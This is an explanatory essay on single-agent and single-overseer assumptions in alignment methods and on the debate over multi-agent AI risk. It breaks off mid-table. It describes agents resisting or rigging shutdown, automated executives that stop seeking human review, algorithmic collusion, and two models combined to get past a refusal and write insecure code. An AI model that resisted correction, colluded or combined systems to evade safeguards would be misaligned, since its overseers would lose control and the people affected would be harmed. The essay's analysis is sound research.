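# Single-Agent and Single-Overseer Assumptions in AI Alignment Techniques

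## What the standard techniques assume about agents, overseers and the world

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers developed its best-known techniques between about 2015 and 2022. Most of these techniques start by assuming one AI system, one person (or one body, such as a company) whose wishes count, and an environment whose rules stay the same while the system learns and acts. Companies now run AI systems in teams and for many users at once, so it matters whether the techniques need these assumptions or were only first developed under them.

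An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal or instruction. A *principal* is the person or body the agent acts for, and whose wishes it is meant to be aligned with. An *overseer* is a human or AI system that judges, corrects or stops an agent. An overseer need not be a principal. For example, a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers oversees the chatbot, but the chatbot does not work for the contractor. *Copies* are separate running instances of one trained model. They share weights (the numbers that training sets) but not context (the text given to each instance), so two copies can have the same dispositions but different information.

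*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes four cases by the number of human principals and AI agents, with the humans listed first: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. One person with one assistant is single/single, and aligning the assistant with that person is called *single-single alignment*. A firm that runs many coding agents is single/multi, a recommendation system that serves a city is multi/single, and the trading programs of rival banks are multi/multi. An institution counts as one human if it is organised well enough for an AI system to model it as one, but it is an open question when institutions meet that condition.

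The number of AI agents in a system is also partly a modelling choice, since a dozen copies under one coordinator could count as twelve agents or as one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats this ambiguity as a safety problem, because several simple systems might form a "super-agent" with goals that none of its members has.

### The shared template

Most of the techniques borrow their mathematics from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard model there is the Markov decision process, or MDP, and the standard task is to find the best policy for it:

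$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, out of a set $S$ of possible states. A distribution $P_0$ gives the chance of each starting state.
- $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, out of a set $A$.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ does not appear in the formula but drives it: it is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
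- $R(s,a)$ is the reward, a single number.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.
- $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, and $\arg\max$ picks the policy with the highest average.

If the agent sees only part of the state, the model becomes a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), and the policy depends on what the agent has seen and done so far.

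That one line contains all three assumptions. There is one $\pi$, so everything else that acts (people, other programs, copies of the agent itself) has to be part of $T$. It can respond to the agent with fixed probabilities, but it cannot learn or plan. There is one $R$, so somebody has already combined the wishes of everyone who counts into one number. $T$ and $R$ stay the same from the first step to the last, which is what *static environment* means here.

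An MDP can include people who react to the agent, as long as the pattern of their reactions stays fixed. For example, it can model pedestrians who step aside for a robot if they keep doing so at the same rate. But if a second agent retrains in response to the first, $T$ changes after the first agent has optimised against it, and $\pi^*$ is optimal for transition dynamics that no longer hold.

### Learning from human comparisons

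Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills in $R$ when nobody can write it down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dropped the usual reward signal and wrote instead: "we assume that there is a human overseer". The overseer watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A *reward model*, a neural network $\hat r$ that scores behaviour, then learns to predict those choices through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

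$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, $o$ and $a$ are the observations and actions in them, and the left side is the predicted chance that the human prefers the first clip. If the model's scores add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, that chance is 73%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the predicted probability of people's actual choices as high as possible.

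The formula has no index for who made each comparison. In the experiments, contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. They call what remains once $\hat r$ exists "a traditional reinforcement learning problem", which assumes a single policy and a fixed environment. The learned reward shifts during training as new comparisons arrive, and they chose learning algorithms that tolerate this, but the shift comes from the estimate improving rather than from people changing their minds.

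Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, carried the method over to the language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, a reward model $r_\theta$ learned to give each answer one score, and training then maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

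where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ the model in training and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting far from that starting point. (A variant adds a term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.)

Ouyang and colleagues make the static assumption in its purest form. Their "bandit environment" presents a random customer prompt, gives a reward for the answer and ends the episode, so no answer affects any later prompt. They also acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a single score averages over their disagreements. The contractors had not written the customers' prompts, so the training relied on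 their guesses about what customers meant.

*Reward modelling* is the research programme around the RLHF method. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) split alignment into learning what the user wants (the reward model) and learning how to achieve it (the policy). They also proposed a recursive version, in which agents already trained this way help the user judge the next, more capable one. They are plainer about scope than the other founding texts, discussing the problem "in the context of aligning a single agent to a single user" and setting aside whose preferences should count and how to trade them off. They defend this by arguing that the approach works for any set of preferences, given enough feedback. That is reasonable, but it presumes that someone has turned many people's preferences into feedback that one reward function can fit.

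### The assistance game

An *assistance game* includes the human in the model as a player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as "a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs". The players are a human, $\mathbf{H}$, who is also the principal, and a single robot, $\mathbf{R}$. Both receive the reward $R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions, and a parameter $\theta$ that encodes what the human wants. The human sees $\theta$ at the start, while the robot has only a prior belief about it and has to learn the rest from what the human does. The parameter is "static", meaning that it is drawn once and never changed.

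In their worked example, a human likes paperclips to degree $\theta$ and staples to degree $1-\theta$. She can make two items, and then the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Ninety paperclips are worth $90\theta$ to her, ninety staples are worth $90(1-\theta)$, and the even split is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is. A robot that knew $\theta$ would split only when $\theta$ was between about 0.44 and 0.56. Her two items therefore matter more as information about $\theta$ than for their own value, and her best choice may differ from what she would make if she were alone. Christiano and colleagues note that RLHF also fits this framework, as a game in which the human's only move is to state preferences.

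The main theorem depends on these assumptions. It shows that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP with a single actor and only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, where $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of $\theta$. General games with hidden information are far harder to solve. The reduction works because the players share one payoff and because $\theta$, which is fixed at the start, is the only private information. If the robot had a second owner with different preferences, the players would no longer share one payoff. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that with several humans the game stops being fully cooperative, and each may gain by misrepresenting what she wants. If $\theta$ changed over time, the human would gain new private information at every step. The assumption of a single robot seems less essential,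 since extra robots that shared the same payoff and saw everything the first one saw would probably not affect the argument.

Fixed preferences are a strong assumption even for one person. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that alignment with a human reward function treats preferences as "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial", and that it becomes unclear what such alignment means once someone's preferences change or conflict across contexts.

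### Corrigibility

An agent that maximises almost any goal achieves less of that goal if somebody switches the agent off or rewrites it, so by default it has a reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. A corrigible agent also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

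For the mathematics they shrank all this to a shutdown button and three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$, a flawed first attempt at writing down their goals, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a function $U$ that meets five demands:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
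2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises $U_N$.

The best candidate they examined pays the agent $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if somebody does, where $a_1$ is the agent's opening action and

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

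The correction makes the two outcomes equally good in expectation, so the agent will sacrifice nothing to make a press more or less likely. It also violates the fourth demand. An agent writing control software for heavy machinery, for example, will not give up even a little to make the machinery obey the button, because $f$ compensates the agent for whatever it would lose if the machinery disobeyed. The agent can also gain by rigging the button to be pressed after bad news. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open.

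This model treats "the programmers" as a single overseer, with one $U_N$, one button and no disagreements. The chance of a press depends only on the agent's own first action, so no second agent can guard the button, break it or press it. The fourth demand does cover other systems, which is unusual for the period, but only those the agent itself builds, and not an agent from another company. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) later showed that a robot unsure of a rational human's goals does best to leave the off switch in her control. It too has one robot and one human, and it leaves "adding a second human" to future work.

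### Scalable oversight

All of the above assumes that the overseer can tell good work from bad. *Scalable oversight* methods let a weaker overseer judge a more capable system, usually with help from AI. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills" that a task requires. They proposed to study it by "sandwiching", which means choosing a task on which the model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts, letting the participants try to get reliable answers out of the model, and using the experts only to grade the result. In a first trial on exam questions and timed reading questions, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.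 Each conversation had one human and one model. The researchers kept the model fixed, which they list as a simplification.

Some proposals in this family use several agents. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two agents argue against each other and a single human picks the winner. Bowman and colleagues describe one model taking both sides, so the debaters may well be copies of the same model. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, models oversight as a game between two players of unequal capability, the overseer and the system it oversees. These are still mostly research methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

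The table sorts the assumptions by how much the results depend on them. "Stated" means that the paper includes the assumption in its definition or scope. "Convenient" means that the set-up uses the assumption but no theorem depends on it. "Needed" means that a proof fails without it.

| Technique | One agent | One principal or overseer | Static environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Convenient: training improves one policy | Stated: "a human overseer", though many contractors judge | Convenient: for language models, each episode ends after one answer |
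| Reward modelling | Stated: "a single agent" | Stated: "a single user" | Convenient |
| Assistance game | Stated: one robot | Needed: all players share one payoff | Needed: $\theta$ never changes |
| Corrigibility (shutdown problem) | Convenient: also covers agents that the agent builds | Convenient: the programmers share one $U_N$ | Needed: the chance of a press depends only on the agent's own action |
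| Scalable oversight (debate) | Not assumed: two rival agents | Stated: one human judge | Convenient |

Fewer cells are marked "needed" than one might expect. Most record a choice of scope, and in those cases the mathematics does not cover what happens with more agents or more people. Only further theory or experiment can show whether the technique carries over.

### Composition and equilibrium

A safety property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member has it alone. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, disputes what it describes as the prevailing assumption in AI safety research, that aligning each agent is enough to align the system. The definitions above don't include this assumption. People make it when they test a model alone and then deploy it in a group.

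Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give a short proof that two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Agent α only sends the number $k$ to its partner. Agent β stops at once unless it receives a message containing $k$, in which case it runs a dangerous program. Alone, α never runs anything and β never receives a message, so both are safe on every input. When they are paired, α's message makes β run the dangerous program.

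The example depends on what "alone" means. A tester who fed β fake messages could in principle find the trigger, and a stricter property, "never runs a dangerous program whatever arrives", does compose in this model. But the stricter test would also reject β in all its harmless pairings, where its partner sends some other number. Franco and Gershenson prove that no list of approved agents can permit exactly the safe pairs. They also show that two programs can reproduce a given dangerous program when one runs on the other's output, even if neither is equivalent to it, so a ban on individual programs would miss such combinations.

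The agents in that proof have no goals. The usual tool for predicting what a group of agents with goals will do is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is *pure* if no player randomises.

Take an invented case. An agent is to buy a ticket for its principal and can ask for approval first or buy at once. An approved ticket is worth 6. An unapproved one is worth 4 on average, because some turn out to be wrong. Alone, the agent does best to ask. Now let two such agents, with different principals, go after the last ticket. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of getting it, and if only one buys at once, that one gets it. The payoffs, with agent 1's first, are:

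| | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 buys at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 asks** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent 1 buys at once** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Buying at once gives each agent a higher payoff whatever the other does (4 against 3 if the other asks first, 2 against 0 if it also buys at once). The only equilibrium is therefore for both to buy without approval, although both principals would be better off if both agents asked. Each agent still serves its own principal faithfully. Each would ask before acting if it were alone, but neither asks when both are present, so this property does not compose.

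The outcome depends on the payoffs. If an unapproved ticket is worth only 2, an agent that buys while the other asks gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by asking, so "both ask" becomes an equilibrium. "Both buy" is still an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each, because an agent that asks while the other buys gets nothing. A game can therefore have both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium, and proving that the safe one exists does not show that the agents will reach it.

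### Why the question is practical

Groups of agents are already common in products. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, cite teams of language-model agents in research tools, software engineering, data analytics and customer service. On the 12 tasks they tested, teams of agents served business goals better than a single agent did but followed the developer's published rules of behaviour less closely. Definitions of an agent only partly reflect this shift to groups. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, adopts a definition in which an agent can call on other agents but still takes its goal from "a human principal".

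Researchers disagree about how to interpret results from such teams. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned as a whole, but concedes that the group studies it cites use different notions of alignment and that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A team may misbehave because sound agents were badly arranged, or because the agents had faults that nobody found while each was working alone.

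## The case for solving one agent and one principal first

If groups of AI systems misbehave mainly because of faults in the individual agents, it makes sense to fix the agents first. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, is probably the best-known defender of this approach. He agrees that coordination plays a part in almost any story about human extinction, but he thinks the disasters people fear from many interacting AI systems mostly depend on failures of single-single alignment, which means aligning one system with one principal. He also thinks coordination among reasonably aligned systems would be much like coordination among people.

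### What counts as an aligned agent

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called a system *intent aligned* if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to do what the user wanted. An aligned agent can also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build a misaligned successor by mistake. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, since it is hard to say what "trying" means for a machine and harder to say what a person "wants".

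Under the narrow definition of alignment, an agent that serves its principal loyally but gets a bad deal in a negotiation, or stumbles into a price war, is incompetent rather than misaligned. Wei Dai objected that this makes some serious problems, such as defending people's values against manipulation by other AI systems, look less important than they are. Christiano replied that a definition should not decide which problems get priority, and that he wanted separate names so that people could compare the problems. His case for starting with alignment therefore has to rest on claims about how groups of agents would behave.

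### Christiano's side of the 2021 exchange

He made several such claims in comments on Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch, a co-author of *ARCHES*, imagines a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another faster and faster. People welcome the cheap goods, but the companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need to survive.

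Christiano thought that the companies in this story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Their automated chief executives could do something much better for the shareholders, know it, and don't care. An aligned chief executive would explain the situation to its board and ask for help. If oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing oxygen as the other machines put into securing electricity. Christiano asked Critch to describe the decisions that an aligned chief executive would make as its company stopped benefiting humanity. (Critch answered that competition would wear alignment down gradually, a claim that belongs to the opposing case.)

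Christiano also argued from numbers. Competition can squeeze out human values only if looking after people is expensive, and he thinks that it is cheap. Suppose that investors on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one who also spends money on living well reinvests 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the second investor's wealth grows by a factor of

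$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99} \approx 6{,}900$$

and the share falls by about 31%.

The calculation leaves out rivals who earn a higher return, for example by letting their AI systems act without human approval. Christiano would attribute most of that advantage to imperfect single-single alignment. If a company must constantly check an agent to keep it aligned, it can move faster by no longer checking. Better alignment methods would shrink this gain, so he sees them as the easiest way to relieve the competitive pressure that worries Critch.

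He also gave practical reasons. Few people worked on alignment in 2021, research fields grow slowly, and AI might advance quickly. He doubted that the market would solve alignment, because customers may be content with a misaligned system that satisfies the board and passes its audits. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* adds that progress on coordination is no substitute, because AI systems could get nearly all the benefits of coordinating with one another without anyone learning how to shape what a new mind wants, or how to oversee a mind more capable than the overseer.

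Four arguments support the general position. Each reduces some kind of group to a case that single-single alignment would cover, and each relies on a condition that may not hold in practice. Someone can accept one argument and reject the rest.

### A group with a decision procedure is one principal

To align an agent, developers need a target that represents what the principal wants. A company board, a household or a country provides one if it has a procedure for reaching decisions. Developers can therefore align an agent with such a group in the same way as with a person.

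In symbols, let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the utility functions of the $n$ members, which record how much each of them values every outcome. The procedure $F$ combines them into one:

$$U = F(u_1, \dots, u_n)$$

The agent then maximises the expected value of $U$. With a single member, $F$ returns $u_1$. On this view, the choice of $F$ is a matter for politics or ethics, and once somebody has chosen $F$, getting an agent to pursue $U$ is the same engineering problem whether $U$ comes from one person or a million.

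This requires that such a procedure exists and is stable. Members have to keep accepting its results, and $U$ must not fluctuate as they learn to manipulate the procedure. The procedure also has to capture what members care about. A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. An agent that maximised the share price would be following the company's procedure while harming the shareholders the procedure is supposed to represent. There is also a security problem, because if a few AI systems take instructions from a whole population, anyone who hijacks the instruction channel controls the systems.

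### Copies with one goal are one agent

Suppose one principal runs $n$ copies of a model that all maximise the same reward $R$. Finding the best joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ is the standard single-agent problem, except that each action now combines the actions of all the copies, so $R(s_t, a_t)$ becomes $R(s_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^n_t)$. No copy can gain by departing from the best joint policy, because all the copies would share the gain, and the policy would not have been the best. If the copies compete because they have different ideas of what the principal wants, at least one of them has misunderstood the principal, and single-single research already deals with that kind of mistake.

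The reduction works only if the copies share both goals and information, and shared weights don't guarantee either. Two copies disposed to "finish my user's task" have opposite goals if their users are bidding for the same house. Even with one user and one goal, two copies repairing the same program can each make a sensible change that breaks the other's, because neither sees the other's context. A good joint policy would prevent this, but someone would have to divide the work in advance, or the copies would have to communicate.

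A shared goal also doesn't ensure that the copies find the best joint policy. For example, two copies that exchange files in an outdated format may keep using it because neither gains by switching alone, even though both would do better if they switched together.

In an aside in their off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that their human and robot could, at the extreme, stand for the human race and "the sum total of all AI systems". They offered the game as an abstract model of situations involving many people and many machines, much as the Prisoner's Dilemma stands in for many kinds of conflict. But the model assumes that the human acts at least roughly in line with one utility function, and that the robot aims to maximise that same function. Applied to everyone at once, it requires humanity to choose fairly consistently and all AI systems to work for humanity, and the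 paper does not establish whether either is possible.

### Other agents are part of the environment

A loyal lawyer needs skill to deal with the opposing lawyer, not a special kind of loyalty. The same is true of an AI agent. An aligned agent tries to get what its principal wants in the world as it is, and other agents are part of that world. Its ability to predict and bargain with them improves with its general ability, so a capable aligned agent will handle other agents without any further alignment technique.

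This argument came up in the thread under Critch's post, where one commenter imagined two countries whose AI systems are mostly loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems, acting in good faith, persuade their governments to commit to automatic retaliation, and a war follows that neither side wanted. The reply was that an AI system powerful enough to be trusted with such decisions should also be able to foresee the danger and warn leaders. Another commenter argued that the outcome depends on how an agent plans. A system trained to play Nash equilibria against its rivals may compete ruthlessly even when that ruins everyone, but an agent that does whatever it predicts its overseers would approve of should get better at bargaining as it becomes more capable in general.

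All this assumes that the other agents do not adapt, or at least that the agent can predict how they will adapt. A very capable agent could try to predict how a rival will retrain in response to it, though the rival may be trying to anticipate those predictions.

The off-switch game also shows that a lot depends on how an agent models the other party. The robot has an action in mind and can take it immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow or forbid it. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to the human. Taking it immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action only when it is good, so the robot waits, which is worth 3 on average (half of 6).

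Now suppose the robot assumes that the human will allow the action with probability $p$, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth only $p \times 1$, which is never more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, whatever the action's possible values, the robot never gains by deferring to a human whose choice is unrelated to the action's value. The robot can still treat the human as part of its environment, as long as its model lets her choice depend on what she knows.

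### People with aligned agents can do the rest

People already settle conflicts of interest through contracts, companies with many shareholders, elections and treaties. Aligned AI systems would give them honest advice, better forecasts and tireless negotiators. Once the relevant people have such systems, the remaining conflicts are ordinary political ones, which people would be better equipped to settle than they are now.

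The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument in the most detail in the comments on Critch's post. He pointed out that economic power was concentrated, with the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounting for over \$40 trillion of a world economy of more than \$130 trillion, and China for over \$14 trillion. The AI industry was more concentrated still. He argued that AI systems aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe would tell the leaders of these powers that unregulated AI could kill them along with everyone else. The leaders would be few enough to strike a bargain and strong enough to impose it on companies. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war rather than to the slower and less successful effort on climate change. He concluded that reasonably effective single-single alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

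Shulman was sceptical of technical research on multi-agent learning for the related reason that aligned systems could do it themselves once they were smart enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed the political side, including how trustworthy superhuman advisers could change how governments work and how credible AI advice could have let societies avoid COVID-19.

Others applied the idea to companies. One commenter asked why the automated chief executives in Critch's story wouldn't each foresee the trouble, propose limits to their boards and then negotiate a deal with the other firms. Another suggested that even agents not designed to cooperate would have an incentive to modify themselves to cooperate if they thought there was a small chance that their rivals would do the same.

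This argument holds only if aligned agents have both the time and a reason to cooperate. Time could run out if automated weapons or markets move faster than people can negotiate, or if AI causes upheaval before it becomes good at designing institutions. Shulman himself noted that his argument could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the leading powers could block them. He also allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought it unlikely. Loyalty to a principal gives an agent a reason to cooperate only when the principal benefits from cooperation. If the principal would gain by making threats or breaking an agreement, a loyal agent may well help.

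*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* rejects the argument's conclusion. It argues that aligning AI systems is not enough to prevent catastrophic bargaining failures between them, and that people cannot safely leave the problem to the systems themselves. It also argues that developers are in a better position to solve the problem than the more far-sighted agents that come after them. Shulman disagrees about how much aligned systems could do later, but he also expects the more important coordination problems to arise between humans while AI is still in development.

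## The case for treating group safety as a separate problem

Christiano and Shulman expect aligned AI systems to help people escape destructive competition, but Andrew Critch expects competition to weaken alignment before that happens. In his view, research that makes each agent obey its principal does little to address the separate problem of how the agents, and the people behind them, will treat one another.

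### Competition among obedient agents

Critch and David Krueger argued in *ARCHES* that a world with one principal and one powerful agent would not stay that way for long. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the system's creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival groups would try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this the *multiplicity thesis*.

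They did not predict whether people would cope. As a hopeful precedent, they cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to ban the production of CFCs 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. They also cite a gloomier one, the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that they attribute to trading algorithms run by competing parties. They concluded that researchers should study problems involving many principals and many agents before society needs the solutions. Few people would object to that in itself, but there is disagreement about how much of a small field's time it deserves while nobody can reliably align even one agent.

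Critch made the stronger argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which gives three versions of his "production web" story. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. In the third, banks keep up by automating too, and regulators demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business until the stricter ones give in. Humanity dies out in all three. Critch blames the pressure to produce, which has the same effect whoever takes each step.

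He calls this kind of pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one member to stay behind. Similarly, Critch argues, aligning or shutting down one company may not stop a race. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and commented as tkgilbert, said that the explanation lies in the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators. (Critch wrote all three endings, of course, so their agreement illustrates his idea but is not evidence for it.)

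Christiano had asked what an aligned chief executive would decide, and Critch answered with a scenario. At first, the automated executive would meet its board regularly to check that it was doing what the board wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the executive to act without meeting first. Even if the executive warned that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less well, the board would tell it to go ahead. Every board would want the other boards to stop doing this, but they would fail to agree on a deal.

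In the same reply, Critch argued that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1 is dangerous. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what matters, a thousand decisions preserve about 90% and a million preserve practically nothing:

$$0.9999^{1{,}000} \approx 0.90 \qquad\qquad 0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

This assumes that losses multiply. If later decisions can correct earlier ones, far more survives.

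Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he answered that a system that keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. Which of them is right may depend on how much effort a review takes. If a few people can review an automated executive in two days, dropping the review looks like a failure of bargaining between companies. If a review takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the problem looks more like the misalignment Christiano described, and better alignment methods would help by making reviews easier.

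Critch also thought companies already had strong commercial reasons to make their systems do what they wanted, so an extra researcher would do more good by working on how AI-run companies and countries could bargain. In 2021 he personally estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity went extinct, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. He said both estimates had fallen considerably over the previous three years.

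### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published a broader survey of what can go wrong, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The survey leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single system. It sorts the remaining failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

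- *Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on rules that told them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Two untrained copies failed in 2 of 40.
- *Conflict* occurs when agents have different goals and end up with an outcome that they could have improved on for at least one party without hurting another. In a test called GovSim, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.
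- *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

The evidence is uneven. The drivers failed because the researchers had taught them opposite habits, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do. The GovSim models date from 2024 or earlier and had no principals to consult. The petrol station evidence comes from a real market, but the stations' algorithms were much simpler than today's agents.

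Still, the classification helps in judging whether these problems will go away as agents become more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but they do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which greater ability may make worse. A better negotiator still has a reason to hide how much its principal would accept, and two agents that both do this can miss a deal that would have suited both sides. A remedy for conflict could also worsen collusion, since a skill that helps two agents avoid a fight could help them fix prices.

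A group can also do harm that its members could not do alone, regardless of their goals. Hammond and colleagues describe an attack that used two models to write insecure code. One was a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the other was a weaker model whose safeguards the attacker had removed. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The weaker model was already unsafe, but testing each model alone would have missed most of the danger.

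Governments have also started to treat group safety as a separate problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists failures in the interaction between agents separately from failures in governing them.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalized the disagreement in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a *delegation game*, each of $n$ principals has one agent, and only the agents act. Each outcome has a value $u^i$ for agent $i$ and a possibly different value $\hat u^i$ for its principal. Four measures, each from 0 to 1, describe the game and how the agents play it.

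- *Individual alignment* (IA) is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are exact opposites.
- *Individual capability* (IC) is how well an agent responds to what the others do. An agent that gets 70% of the way from its worst available result to its best scores 0.7.
- *Collective alignment* (CA) is how closely the agents' preferences match those of the group as a whole. It is 1 only if all of them want the same thing.
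- *Collective capability* (CC) is how much better the agents do together than they would by each playing for itself. If every agent is fully capable, 0 means that they do no better than in their worst Nash equilibrium, and 1 means that they reach the highest possible average.

Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten, or adding a constant, doesn't change what it prefers. Sourbut and colleagues therefore rescale the utilities before comparing them. If $\nu$ marks the rescaled version and $m$ measures the size of a difference, then

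$$\mathrm{IA}^i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, m\!\left(\hat u^i_\nu - u^i_\nu\right)$$

Now take an invented prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individual interest defeats everyone. Two farms draw water from the same underground source, and each has an AI agent that controls its pump. Both agents are perfectly obedient. Each values every outcome exactly as its farmer does and never makes a mistake. The payoffs, with farm 1's first, are:

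| | Agent 2 pumps lightly | Agent 2 pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
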